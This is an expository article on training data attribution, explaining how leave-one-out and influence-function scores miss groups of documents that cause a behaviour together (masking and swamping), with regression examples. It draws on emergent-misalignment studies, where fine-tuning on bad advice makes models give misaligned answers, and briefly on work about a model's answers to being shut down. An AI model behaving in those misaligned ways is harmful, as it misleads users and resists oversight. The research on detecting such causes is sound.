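# Masking and swamping in leave-one-out attribution: when groups of training documents cause a harmful behaviour together

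## Attributing a behaviour by removing training examples

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. When a language model gives harmful answers and the training data is suspected, an engineer has to find the documents responsible among thousands or billions of others. Most methods score each document separately, by estimating how the model would differ if that document had been absent. Statisticians have long done the same with single data points in a regression, and they know that it can mislead in two ways. Several outliers can hide one another, which is called masking, and they can make ordinary points look like outliers, which is called swamping.

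Emergent misalignment is the main example of a harmful behaviour with a known training cause. It occurs when a finished model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, and then behaves harmfully on questions unrelated to that data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the harm as uneven from question to question. Experimenters choose the bad dataset themselves, so they know roughly where the behaviour came from, but they don't know which examples in it matter most.

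### From a behaviour to a number

Attributing a behaviour to training examples requires measuring the behaviour as a number. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used the rate of misaligned answers. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then gave it 44 prompts, ranging from what it would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. They collected ten answers per prompt, had a second model score each from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and counted any score below 3 as misaligned. The second model rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

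The other common choice is the log-probability of one particular answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) looked for the training sequences that made an AI assistant more likely to give a particular refusal when a user asked it to consent to being shut down. A log-probability varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so it is easy to differentiate. But it covers only one wording of the answer, so it can fall while the model still refuses in other words.

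A rate is closer to what people worry about, but it is noisy. With 440 completions and a true rate of 45%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, even if the completions are independent. A rate of thresholded scores also has no useful gradient. Paulo and colleagues therefore computed their attribution scores by weighting the gradient of each sampled completion by the difference between its judge score and the average for that question, so that aligned and misaligned completions counted with opposite signs. They then used the rate to check the attribution scores, training twelve models for each filtered dataset.

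### Leave-one-out and leave-group-out effects

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters fitted on all $n$ training examples, $\hat\theta_{-S}$ the parameters fitted after removing a set $S$, and $f$ the chosen quantity. The effect of removing $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-S}).$$

This is the leave-one-out effect when $S$ contains one example and the leave-group-out effect when $S$ contains several. With this sign convention, a positive value means the examples were raising the quantity. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) define influence in regression the same way in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, and stress that the influence of a set differs in kind from that of a single point because observations interact.

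The career-advice experiment gives leave-group-out effects for three groups of 1,180 examples, each 20% of a dataset in which every example is bad advice. Removing a random group barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the examples with the highest attribution scores lowered it from 45% to about 40%, an effect of +5 points, and removing those with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, an effect of about −10 points.

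Such effects are harder to measure for single documents. Five points spread over 1,180 documents is about 0.004 points each, far below the noise in the rate. The outcome also varies with random initialisation and the order of the data, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Data Attribution* that this randomness can obscure the signal in influence scores too. Measuring each effect also requires at least one new fine-tuning run, and a dataset of 5,900 examples has 5,900 leave-one-out effects and about 17.4 million leave-two-out effects. Researchers therefore estimate the effects, using methods derived from a case where removal has an exact formula.

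### Deleting one case from a regression

Least squares fits an outcome $y_i$ as a weighted sum of $p$ predictors $x_i$. It picks the coefficients $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, where the rows of $X$ are the observations, to minimise the sum of squared errors. Two quantities from this fit determine the effect of deleting observation $i$.

The residual is the gap between the observed and the fitted outcome:

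$$e_i = y_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta.$$

Leverage measures how strongly an observation's position lets it pull the fitted model towards itself:

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

The leverage of observation $i$ is the rate at which the fitted value at $x_i$ changes as $y_i$ changes. It depends only on the predictors, so an observation can have high leverage whatever its outcome. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $p$, so their average is $p/n$. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, call an observation a leverage point if its leverage is above $2p/n$.

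Deleting observation $i$ takes one term out of $X^\top X$ and one out of $X^\top y$. A standard identity for updating a matrix inverse after such a change then gives the new coefficients without a refit:

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-i} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\, e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The numerator combines the observation's position with its residual. The denominator corrects for the observation's own effect on the fitted line. An observation with leverage 0.9 pulls the line most of the way to itself, so its residual is only a tenth of the error the model would make there if it were fitted without that observation. Dividing the residual by $1-h_i$ recovers the full error.

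The formula gives one change per coefficient, and an analyst usually wants a single number. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed

$$D_i = \frac{(\hat\beta_{-i}-\hat\beta)^\top X^\top X(\hat\beta_{-i}-\hat\beta)}{p\,s^2} = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e_i}{s\sqrt{1-h_i}},$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated error variance and $t_i$ the studentized residual, that is, the residual divided by its own standard error. Cook's distance is the total squared movement of all the fitted values when observation $i$ goes, on a scale that allows comparison between datasets. Cook also gave it a statistical reading. Comparing $D_i$ with an F distribution shows which confidence region around $\hat\beta$ has the new estimate on its edge, and in an uncomplicated analysis each deletion should stay well inside the 10% region.

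For example, we can fit a line through the origin to five points, four of them at $x=1, y=1$ and the fifth at $x=4, y=8$. The slope is $36/20 = 1.8$.

| | Residual | Leverage | Slope after deletion | Leave-one-out effect on the slope | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each near point | −0.8 | 0.05 | 1.842 | −0.042 | 0.04 |
| The far point | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 16 |

All five residuals have the same size, yet deleting the far point moves the slope nineteen times as much as deleting a near one. The size of the residuals therefore doesn't show which point affects the slope most.

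### The influence function

A neural network has no such deletion formula. The usual substitute is to ask what happens when one example's weight changes very slightly, and to extrapolate from there to full removal. Suppose training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over the examples, and give example $m$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z_m,\theta).$$

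Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ cancels the example's own term and so removes it. The influence function is the derivative at $\varepsilon=0$. For the parameters, and then by the chain rule for the behaviour $f$, it is

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_m,\hat\theta), \qquad \frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z_m,\hat\theta).$$

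The second formula has three parts, described here from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts the push into a displacement of the parameters, which is smaller along directions that the rest of the data constrains more strongly. The gradient of $f$ converts the displacement into a change in behaviour. Dividing the result by $n$ gives the estimated leave-one-out effect, $a_m = \frac1n\,\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}$.

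The error from this extrapolation can be seen in linear regression. Welsch and Kuh differentiated the least-squares coefficients with respect to one observation's weight and obtained $(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i e_i$ at full weight, which is the deletion formula without the $1-h_i$ in the denominator. The derivative is close to the true change for the near points in the table (−0.040 against −0.042), but for the far point it gives 0.16 when the true change is 0.80. The approximation is worst for the observations with the most leverage, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to know about.

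The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which neural network training normally doesn't. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in these models. They treat the scores as estimates of a more local response, in which the model stays close to its trained parameters. Large models also require approximating the inverse Hessian.

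### Why a group's score is a sum

Now give the extra weight $\varepsilon$ to every member of a set $S$ at once. The added term in the objective is a sum of losses, its gradient is a sum of gradients, and the same derivation gives the estimate

$$A(S) = \sum_{m\in S} a_m.$$

This score is additive. Every $a_m$ is computed from the model fitted on all the data, with the same $\hat\theta$ and $H$, so it doesn't depend on which other documents are removed. Adding document $j$ to the removal set changes the estimate by $a_j$, whether the set already contains a hundred near-copies of $j$ or none. The interaction between two documents, $\Delta(\{i,j\})-\Delta(\{i\})-\Delta(\{j\})$, is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out. An additive score always sets this interaction to zero. A hundred documents that each score zero therefore get a group score of zero, however much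 removing them together would change the model.

More accurate scores for single examples would not solve this problem. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that in linear regression, picking the top-scoring observations can miss the most influential group even when every leave-one-out effect is exact. Its formula for the true group effect contains an infinite series of matrix terms, and the influence estimate keeps only the first. Deng and colleagues note that work on groups still often assumes additivity. That assumption is attractive because it makes the top $k$ examples in the ranking the group of size $k$ with the largest effect.

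In the filtering experiments described above, Paulo and colleagues removed the top 20% of documents and retrained, and the rate fell by five points. This drop is a true leave-group-out effect that includes interactions, but they chose the group using an additive ranking. The experiment shows that the ranking is informative. It does not show whether removing a different 1,180 documents would have lowered the rate much further. The researchers say that their method cannot reveal interactions between types of training example.

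### Outlying, influential and harmful-looking examples

It is easy to confuse whether a training example is unlike the rest, whether removing it would change the model, and whether its content looks bad. Statisticians distinguished the first two long ago in regression, but Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, still found the measures of them "bewilderingly" numerous.

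An outlier can lie far from the other data or break the pattern they follow, but only breaking the pattern reliably threatens the fit. *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, demonstrates this with points whose fitted slope is 1.96. Adding a point that is extreme on both axes but lies along the line changes the slope only to 2.00. Adding a point whose coordinates are each fairly typical, but whose combination breaks the pattern, lowers it to 1.69.

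A large residual is no better a guide to influence. Cook reanalysed a dataset on US employment from 1947 to 1962, in which 1956 has the largest studentized residual and 1962 the largest leverage. Deleting 1951 moves the estimates most, and that year ranks high on both measures but first on neither. An influential point can even have a residual of zero. In one of four datasets by the statistician Frank Anscombe, ten points share a single $x$ value and an eleventh has a much larger one. The fitted line passes exactly through the eleventh point, so the residual plot looks fine, but without that point the data could not determine a slope.

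In experiments on language models, Paulo and colleagues compared their influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects unsafe text. WildGuard marked all the bad-advice examples as unsafe, so the researchers ranked them by how confident it was. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. They also trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and better than the influence scores did, but filtering by influence worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard. Recognising bad advice and finding the bad advice that changes the model are evidently different tasks, although they overlap. *Concept Influence* (2026) ran similar tests on two other models and also found that some examples within one bad category produce more misalignment than others.

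Conversely, a low influence score does not show that an example is harmless. Most of the low-scoring examples in the career-advice data still produced a misaligned model when Paulo and colleagues trained on them alone. A random 5% of the dataset, about 295 documents, gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than all 5,900, yet removing a random 20% from the full dataset made almost no difference. A group of documents that is enough to cause the behaviour by itself can therefore have a removal effect close to zero, because so many similar documents remain.

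## Masking and swamping in outlier detection

Even in a simple list of measurements, outliers can mask one another, as near-duplicate documents do. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection*, worked out when this happens for a test that William R. Thompson published in 1935.

### Why two outliers can pass a test for one

Thompson's criterion helps an experimenter decide whether to throw out a suspicious measurement. For each of $N$ measurements it takes the distance from the sample mean in units of the sample's own standard deviation:

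$$\tau_i = \frac{x_i-\bar x}{s}, \qquad s^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

The experimenter rejects any measurement whose $|\tau|$ exceeds a limit, which depends on how many sound measurements the experimenter is willing to lose. At the level Pearson and Chandra Sekar mostly used, the criterion wrongly rejects an average of one measurement in every ten samples when all the data come from a single normal distribution. Unlike most earlier criteria, Thompson's did not assume that the experimenter already knew the true standard deviation, and its rate of false rejections was exact.

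The difficulty is that the outliers themselves enter $s$. Take ten readings, nine of them 0 and one of them 100. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation 30, so the odd reading has $\tau = 3$. The limit for ten readings is about 2.29, and the experimenter rejects it. Now change a second reading to 100. The mean becomes 20 and the standard deviation 40, so both odd readings have $\tau = 2$ and both stay. Moving them out to 1,000 or to a million makes no difference, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. With $N-2$ readings at zero and two at $d$,

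$$\bar x = \frac{2d}{N}, \qquad s = \frac{d\sqrt{2(N-2)}}{N}, \qquad \tau = \frac{d-\bar x}{s} = \sqrt{\frac{N-2}{2}},$$

and $d$ has dropped out.

Two outliers on opposite sides of the rest can reach slightly larger $\tau$ values than two on the same side. The squares of all the $\tau$ values add up to $N$, so if two of them are at least $t$ in size, then $2t^2$ cannot exceed $N$, and $t$ is at most $\sqrt{N/2}$. For ten measurements that is 2.24, still below the limit for rejection. Pearson and Chandra Sekar extended the argument to larger groups. At their chosen level, an experimenter with fewer than 11 measurements can never reject more than one, with fewer than 22 never more than two, and with fewer than 32 never more than three. These figures assume the arrangement most favourable to rejection, in which all the other measurements are identical, so real samples have to be larger. Rejecting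 two equal outliers on the same side takes at least 15 measurements.

Rejecting the worst measurement, recomputing the mean and standard deviation, and testing again can remedy this only if the first test rejects something. Pearson and Chandra Sekar pointed out that this process "may never get started". They drew five small samples with outliers that anyone would spot by eye, and the criterion rejected nothing in four of them.

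A test designed for pairs could compare the average of the two most extreme measurements with the overall mean. It would detect two outliers on the same side but be useless for two on opposite sides. The experimenter also can't choose the test after looking at the data, because almost any sample has some feature that looks exceptional to someone searching for one, and the stated error rate would no longer hold. Pearson and Chandra Sekar compared the statistician to a carpenter who goes to an unknown job with only one tool. They still recommended Thompson's criterion for cases with a single outlier.

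### Masking and swamping in regression

Outliers in a regression inflate the estimated error variance and move the fitted line. Both effects can hide the outliers, and the shift in the line can also make other points look like outliers. Peña and Yohai (1992), in *The Detection of Influential Subsets in Linear Regression Using an Influence Matrix*, apply the terms masking and swamping to outliers. Roberts, Zheng and Martin, in *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression*, extend both terms to influence. In their usage, a masked observation's influence becomes visible only after the analyst deletes one or more other observations.

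Masking means that an example looks unimportant, or not outlying, only because other examples like it are present. Swamping means that an ordinary example looks influential, or outlying, only because of other, truly deviant examples. *Outliagnostics* (Pham and Dang, 2019) defines both terms by what happens to a second point when the first outlier is deleted. If the second point now emerges as an outlier, the first was masking it, and if it stops looking like one, the first was swamping it.

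Peña and Yohai give two small datasets, one showing masking and the other swamping. Each contains eight points close to the line $y = 1+x$, with $x$ from 1 to 8, plus two points at $x=12$, where the line gives $y=13$. In the masking dataset, the two extra points have $y=19$ and $y=20$. In the swamping dataset, they have $y=13$ and $y=7$.

| Dataset | Point examined | Cook's distance | Cook's distance after deleting the other point at $x=12$ |
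|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | (12, 19), an outlier | 0.23 | 5.1 |
| Swamping | (12, 13), on the line | 0.83 | 0.003 |

In the masking dataset, the two outliers pull the fitted line up to 17.8 at $x=12$. The lower outlier is 6 units from the true line, but its residual is only 1.2, and its Cook's distance is smaller than the 0.29 of the ordinary point at $x=1$. In the swamping dataset, the low outlier pulls the line down to 10.8, which leaves the good point 2.2 units above the line. That good point has a Cook's distance of 0.83, while the other eight good points are each below 0.06.

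The number of outliers matters as well as their distance. Atkinson (2009), in *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search*, uses deletion residuals, which compare each observation with the prediction from a line fitted without it. An observation therefore cannot affect the line it is compared with. When Atkinson adds one remote point to 17 readings that lie along a line, its deletion residual is about 4, which is clearly large. With a cluster of four points well off the line, the plot of deletion residuals shows no structure, because the line used to judge each of the four is still fitted to the other three.

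Leroy and Rousseeuw warn in *A New Algorithm for Resistant Regression* that an outlier can distort a least-squares fit so much that good observations have large residuals and the outlier does not. They demonstrate this on 21 observations from a plant that oxidises ammonia to nitric acid. After least squares, the largest residual is 2.2 standard deviations from zero, within the cutoff of 2.5. After a robust fit, which follows the majority of the data, the residuals of observations 1, 3, 4 and 21 are between 6 and 8 standard deviations from zero. Many statisticians had already studied this dataset, and most had identified the same four outliers. Observation 2, at 3.7, is borderline.

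Correlation between predictors can change whether an analyst encounters masking or swamping. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* reports a simulation of 100 observations, five of them contaminated.

With independent predictors, Cook's distance and a related method called local influence both found most of the five. With correlated predictors, the same 2025 paper found more swamping in Cook's distance and more masking in local influence.

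### Joint and conditional influence

In 1995, A. J. Lawrance distinguished two kinds of influence that the word "masking" had conflated. Joint influence is how far the fit moves when the analyst deletes two observations at once, and conditional influence is how much difference one observation makes after the other has been deleted. Poon and Poon (2001), in *Conditional local influence in case‐weights linear regression*, stress that the two are distinct in nature and that a method that finds joint influence can still miss conditional influence.

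Polselli (2023), in *Influence Analysis with Panel Data*, writes both as versions of Cook's distance. In the notation used earlier, and for single observations, they are

$$C_{ij} = \frac{(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-ij})^\top X^\top X\,(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-ij})}{p\,s^2}, \qquad C_{i(j)} = \frac{(\hat\beta_{-j}-\hat\beta_{-ij})^\top X_{-j}^\top X_{-j}\,(\hat\beta_{-j}-\hat\beta_{-ij})}{p\,s^2}.$$

Joint influence $C_{ij}$ is measured from the full fit, whereas conditional influence $C_{i(j)}$ measures the effect of deleting $i$ once $j$ has already been removed. Dividing $C_{i(j)}$ by the ordinary Cook's distance of $i$ shows how the presence of $j$ alters the apparent importance of $i$. Polselli says that $j$ masks $i$ if this ratio is above 1 and boosts $i$ if it is below 1. One observation can mask or boost another without the reverse being true. In data on exchange rates and productivity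 in nine eurozone countries, Polselli found that Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands masked the influence of Spain, while Austria and Finland boosted it.

The same definitions apply to larger groups, and Peña and Yohai give two real examples. One is a cluster of 47 stars, including four giants that lie far from the trend of the others. The giants have Cook's distances of 0.06, 0.14, 0.23 and 0.41 when deleted one at a time, but a joint distance of 41.4 when deleted together.

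The other example, 24 observations on international phone calls in Belgium, shows why joint influence isn't enough. Six consecutive observations are outliers, but none has a Cook's distance above 0.27. Deleting all six together gives 6.7, so joint deletion unmasks them. But deleting the four observations that follow gives 6.9, although these mostly agree with the earlier trend. Conditional influence separates the two groups, because the joint influence of the last four drops from 6.9 to 0.8 once the six outliers are deleted. Peña and Yohai suspect that one of the four may also be an outlier, but the other three seem sound.

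*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) notes in a short history of the subject that how strongly two observations mask each other depends on their residuals, their leverages and $x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j$. This last quantity is the rate at which the fitted value at one observation changes with the outcome at the other, and it is large when the two observations lie far out in the same direction.

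### Ten culprits and one ordinary point

An example small enough to check by hand shows both failures at once. Fit a line through the origin to 86 points:

- 75 points at $x=1$ or $x=-1$, all with $y=0$
- one ordinary point at $(5, 0)$
- ten culprits, all at $(10, 10)$

The first 76 points lie exactly on a flat line, and only the culprits give the data any slope. The slope through the origin is $\sum xy/\sum x^2$. The culprits contribute 1,000 to the numerator and 1,000 to the denominator, and the other points contribute 0 and 100. The slope is therefore $1000/1100 = 0.909$.

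| Deleted | Residual of each point | Leverage | Cook's distance | New slope | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point at $x=\pm1$ | ∓0.909 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.910 | −0.001 |
| The ordinary point | −4.545 | 0.023 | 0.46 | 0.930 | −0.021 |
| One culprit | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.085 | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| All ten culprits | 0.909 | | | 0.000 | 0.909 |

Deleting one culprit moves the slope by only 0.009, because the other nine keep the slope close to where it was. Deleting the ordinary point moves it by more than twice as much. The residuals are just as misleading. Each culprit misses the line by exactly as much as the 75 points near the origin do, while the ordinary point has an absolute studentized residual of 4.4 and would look like the one obvious error in the data. If the points were documents and the slope a harmful behaviour, ranking the documents by the size of their leave-one-out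 effects would put one that did not cause the behaviour above all ten that did.

Leverage does identify the harmful points here. Each has a leverage of 0.091, well over the $2p/n$ threshold of 0.023. But ten points at $(10, 0)$ would have the same leverage and do no harm.

With all ten culprits removed, the slope is zero, and deleting the ordinary point changes nothing. The point had influence only while the culprits were present, when it pulled the slope down towards the value that the other 75 points support. An analyst who deleted it as suspicious, but kept the culprits, would raise the slope to 0.930 and make the fit worse.

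The pattern becomes stronger with more culprits. With $m$ of them, the slope is

$$\hat\beta_m = \frac{100m}{100+100m} = \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

This is also the joint effect of deleting them all, since the slope without them is zero. Deleting a single culprit changes the slope by

$$\frac{m}{m+1}-\frac{m-1}{m} = \frac{1}{m(m+1)}.$$

| Culprits | Effect of deleting one culprit | Effect of deleting all culprits | Size of the ordinary point's effect |
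|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.833 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.909 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.002 |

As the number of culprits $m$ grows, their joint effect rises towards 1 and each one's own effect shrinks roughly as $1/m^2$. The ordinary point's effect shrinks more slowly. It is $m^2/(4m+3)$ times the effect of one culprit, so it is larger than any culprit's effect once there are five or more, and about 25 times as large when there are a hundred.

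Testing pairs would not expose the culprits here. Polselli argues that joint and conditional measures will always detect a unit that matters together with another one, which is reasonable for groups of two, but this group has ten. Deleting two of them moves the slope by 0.0202, less than the 0.0211 from deleting the ordinary point alone. Conditional influence gives only a faint hint of the group, because deleting one culprit raises the next one's effect only from 0.009 to 0.011.

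Deleting the culprits one after another changes the slope very little at first. The first deletion lowers it by 0.009, the ninth by 0.167 and the tenth by 0.5, which is more than half of the total. Meanwhile, the ordinary point's effect grows from 0.021 with ten culprits present to 0.071 with one, then falls to zero when the last is deleted. Someone who stopped after nine deletions would therefore have more reason to suspect the ordinary point than at the start.

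To see the joint effect directly, the analyst would have to delete the right ten points together, and there are about 3.5 trillion ways to choose ten points from 86.

### The Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data

In 1984 the statisticians Hawkins, Bradu and Kass published an artificial dataset that has since become a standard test for this problem. It has 75 observations, each with three predictors and an outcome, and SAS's *Hawkins-Bradu-Kass Data* lists them all. Its layout resembles the ten-culprit example:

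- Observations 15 to 75 have predictors between 0 and 3.4 and outcomes between −1 and 0.9.
- Observations 1 to 10 are the bad points. Their predictors are near 10, 20 and 30, and their outcomes are near 10.
- Observations 11 to 14 have predictors even further out, but their outcomes are close to zero, in line with the main group.

RDocumentation lists all of the first 14 observations as outliers, while Peña and Yohai call observations 11 to 14 good observations with high leverage. Both descriptions are right, since these four have extreme predictor values but follow the main trend. Each diagnostic needs to separate them from the ten bad observations.

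| Diagnostic | Bad points (1–10) | Good remote points (11–14) |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage above $2p/n = 0.107$ | Flags none | Flags 12, 13 and 14 |
| Mahalanobis distance above 3.06 | Flags none | Flags 12 and 14 |
| Studentized residual above 2.5 in size | Flags none | Flags all four |
| Cook's distance | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.35, 0.85, 0.25 and 2.11 |
| Robust distance above 3.06 | Flags all ten | Flags all four |
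| Residual from a robust fit | Large for all ten | Small for all four |

The first four rows are classical diagnostics, and none of them flags any of the bad points. (Peña and Yohai's table lists a Cook's distance of 0.035 for observation 11, but the value computed from the data is 0.35.) The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation's predictors lie from their average, allowing for how the predictors vary together. It carries the same information as leverage, and the two rows differ over observation 13 only because their conventional cut-offs do. According to RDocumentation, classical methods show only 12, 13 and 14 as outliers. This is true of leverage but leaves out observation 11, which has a studentized residual of −3.7.

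The distance measures don't flag the bad points because ten of them are enough to shift the average of the predictors and stretch their estimated spread, as Pearson and Chandra Sekar's two outliers stretched $s$. The residuals don't reveal them either, because the bad points pull the fitted surface towards themselves. Least squares predicts outcomes of about 6 to 7 at their positions, which is off by 2.6 to 4.5. The same surface predicts between 4 and 9 for the good remote points, whose real outcomes are near zero. Its prediction for one of these, observation 12, is off by 9.4, about twice the largest error for any bad point.

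SAS's analysis uses a robust distance, which takes its centre and spread from a compact majority of the data. The first 14 observations all have robust distances of at least 29, against a cut-off of 3.06, and no other observation exceeds the cut-off. This unmasks the ten bad observations but does not distinguish them from the four good ones. To separate them, SAS also uses the residuals from a fit that minimises the median squared residual. These residuals are large for observations 1 to 10 and small for 11 to 14, the reverse of the least-squares result.

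Minimising the sum of absolute residuals is less sensitive to outliers than least squares, but it still gets this dataset wrong. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) reports that observations 11 to 14 again have the largest residuals under this fit. Using absolute values limits the influence of a large residual, but an observation in an extreme position can still pull the fit towards itself.

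Deleting whole groups gives conflicting results until the analyst tests each group after deleting the other. Peña and Yohai computed the joint Cook's distance of each group, together with an F statistic that measures how much better the model fits without the group. The bad ten have the larger Cook's distance, 33.7 against 13.4 for the good four. But the good four have the larger F statistic, 181 against 110, so by that measure they look like the worse outliers. After the bad ten are deleted, the F statistic for the good four falls to 0.63, and they no longer look like outliers. After the good four are deleted, the Cook's distance of the bad ten rises from 33.7 to 835.

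That jump shows what would happen if an analyst trusted the classical flags and removed observations 11 to 14. No good observations would then hold the fitted surface down at that end, so it would move up toward the bad points, and the residual standard deviation would fall from 2.25 to about 0.7. The model would appear to fit much better than before, even though the analyst had removed four good observations and kept all ten bad ones.

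## Why the effects of single deletions do not add up

For least squares, an exact formula gives the effect of removing any set of observations, and it shows where masking comes from. The effect is a fraction in which each removed observation contributes its own term to the numerator, but removing several also shrinks the denominator they share.

### The exact effect of removing a set

Take a line through the origin, with slope $\hat\beta = \sum x_iy_i/\sum x_i^2$. Least squares picks the slope at which the products of predictor and residual cancel out:

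$$\sum_{i=1}^n x_ie_i = 0.$$

The product $w_i = x_ie_i$ is the observation's score. The observation raises the slope if its score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. The square $c_i = x_i^2$ is its curvature, which measures how strongly the observation resists changes in the slope.

Now remove a set $S$. All the scores add up to zero, so the scores of the remaining observations must add up to minus the total that was removed. Writing each remaining $y_i$ as $\hat\beta x_i + e_i$ then gives

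$$\sum_{i\notin S}x_iy_i = \hat\beta\,G(S) - W(S), \qquad W(S)=\sum_{i\in S}x_ie_i, \qquad G(S)=\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2.$$

Dividing by $G(S)$ turns the left side into the new slope, and rearranging gives the identity on which Konrad and Kuschnig base their work:

$$\Delta(S) = \hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{W(S)}{G(S)}.$$

The effect of removing a set is the removed score divided by the remaining curvature. This is exact for a set of any size, and for a single observation it reduces to the deletion formula given earlier. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, prove the version for several predictors:

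$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S} = \left(X_{-S}^\top X_{-S}+\lambda I\right)^{-1}X_S^\top e_S.$$

Here $\lambda$ is zero for ordinary least squares and positive for ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

The additive influence estimate $A(S)$ has the same numerator, but its denominator is the curvature of the full dataset, $\sum x_i^2$. With one predictor, the leverage of an observation is its share of that total. If $h_S$ is the sum of the leverages in $S$, then

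$$\Delta(S) = \frac{A(S)}{1-h_S}.$$

So the influence estimate is always too small, by a factor that depends only on the total leverage of the removed set. If the total is 0.05, the true effect is about 5% larger than the estimate. If it is 0.9, the true effect is ten times the estimate. In the ten-culprit example, the total is 10/11 and the factor is 11, although no culprit has a leverage above 0.1.

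Adding up exact single-deletion effects is only slightly better, because each term accounts for the leverage of its own observation but not for that of the others deleted with it.

### How one deletion changes the next

Suppose $S$ has already gone and observation $i$ goes next. Subtracting one fraction from the other gives the additional effect:

$$\Delta(S\cup\{i\})-\Delta(S) = \frac{w_iG(S)+c_iW(S)}{G(S)\,\bigl(G(S)-c_i\bigr)} = \frac{x_i\bigl(e_i+x_i\Delta(S)\bigr)}{G(S)-c_i}.$$

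Konrad and Kuschnig give the first form. The second is easier to interpret because the bracket in its numerator is the residual of observation $i$ from the line fitted without $S$. Earlier deletions move the line, which changes this residual. They also reduce the curvature, so the next deletion moves the line further for a given residual.

An observation that lies exactly on the fitted line has a score of zero, so deleting it alone changes nothing. After $S$ is deleted, deleting that observation too moves the slope by $c_i\Delta(S)/(G(S)-c_i)$, in the same direction as the removal of $S$ did. A single-deletion effect can even have the wrong sign. If an outlier lies just below a line that it and its neighbours have pulled up, deleting it alone raises the slope, although deleting it after its neighbours would lower the slope.

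### Amplification and cancellation

*Most Influential Subset Selection* distinguishes two forms of non-additivity. In amplification, the effect of a group is much larger than the sum of its members' effects. The simplest case is a set of $k$ identical observations, each with leverage $h$. *Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } k \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{k(1-h)}{1-kh},$$

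which is always greater than $k$. The ratio has no upper limit as the copies' total leverage $kh$ approaches 1.

Amplification can also change which group looks most important. If we fit a line through the origin to two points at $(3,4)$, two at $(1,6)$ and four at $(1,-3)$, the slope is 1.

| Removed | New slope | Effect | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point at (3, 4) | 0.800 | 0.200 | |
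| One point at (1, 6) | 0.783 | 0.217 | |
| Both points at (1, 6) | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.435 |
| Both points at (3, 4) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

The points at $(1,6)$ have large residuals and the largest single-deletion effects, so they rank first. But the two points at $(3,4)$ mask each other, and removing both has more than twice the effect.

In cancellation, removing a group has less effect than removing only part of it, even though every member has a positive effect on its own. This can happen when the model has an intercept, but not to the slope of a line through the origin, where two observations that each raise the slope always reinforce each other. For example, a line with an intercept fitted to the four points $(-3,0)$, $(-1,-6)$, $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$ again has a slope of 1.

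- Deleting $(-1,-6)$ lowers the slope to 0.643, an effect of 0.357.
- Deleting $(1,2)$ lowers it to 0.929, an effect of 0.071.
- Deleting both lowers it to 0.667, an effect of 0.333.

The single effects add up to 0.429, but the joint effect is smaller than that of deleting $(-1,-6)$ alone. With all four points present, $(1,2)$ lies above the line and raises the slope slightly. Deleting $(-1,-6)$ raises the middle of the line and leaves $(1,2)$ below it, so deleting $(1,2)$ as well brings the slope back up.

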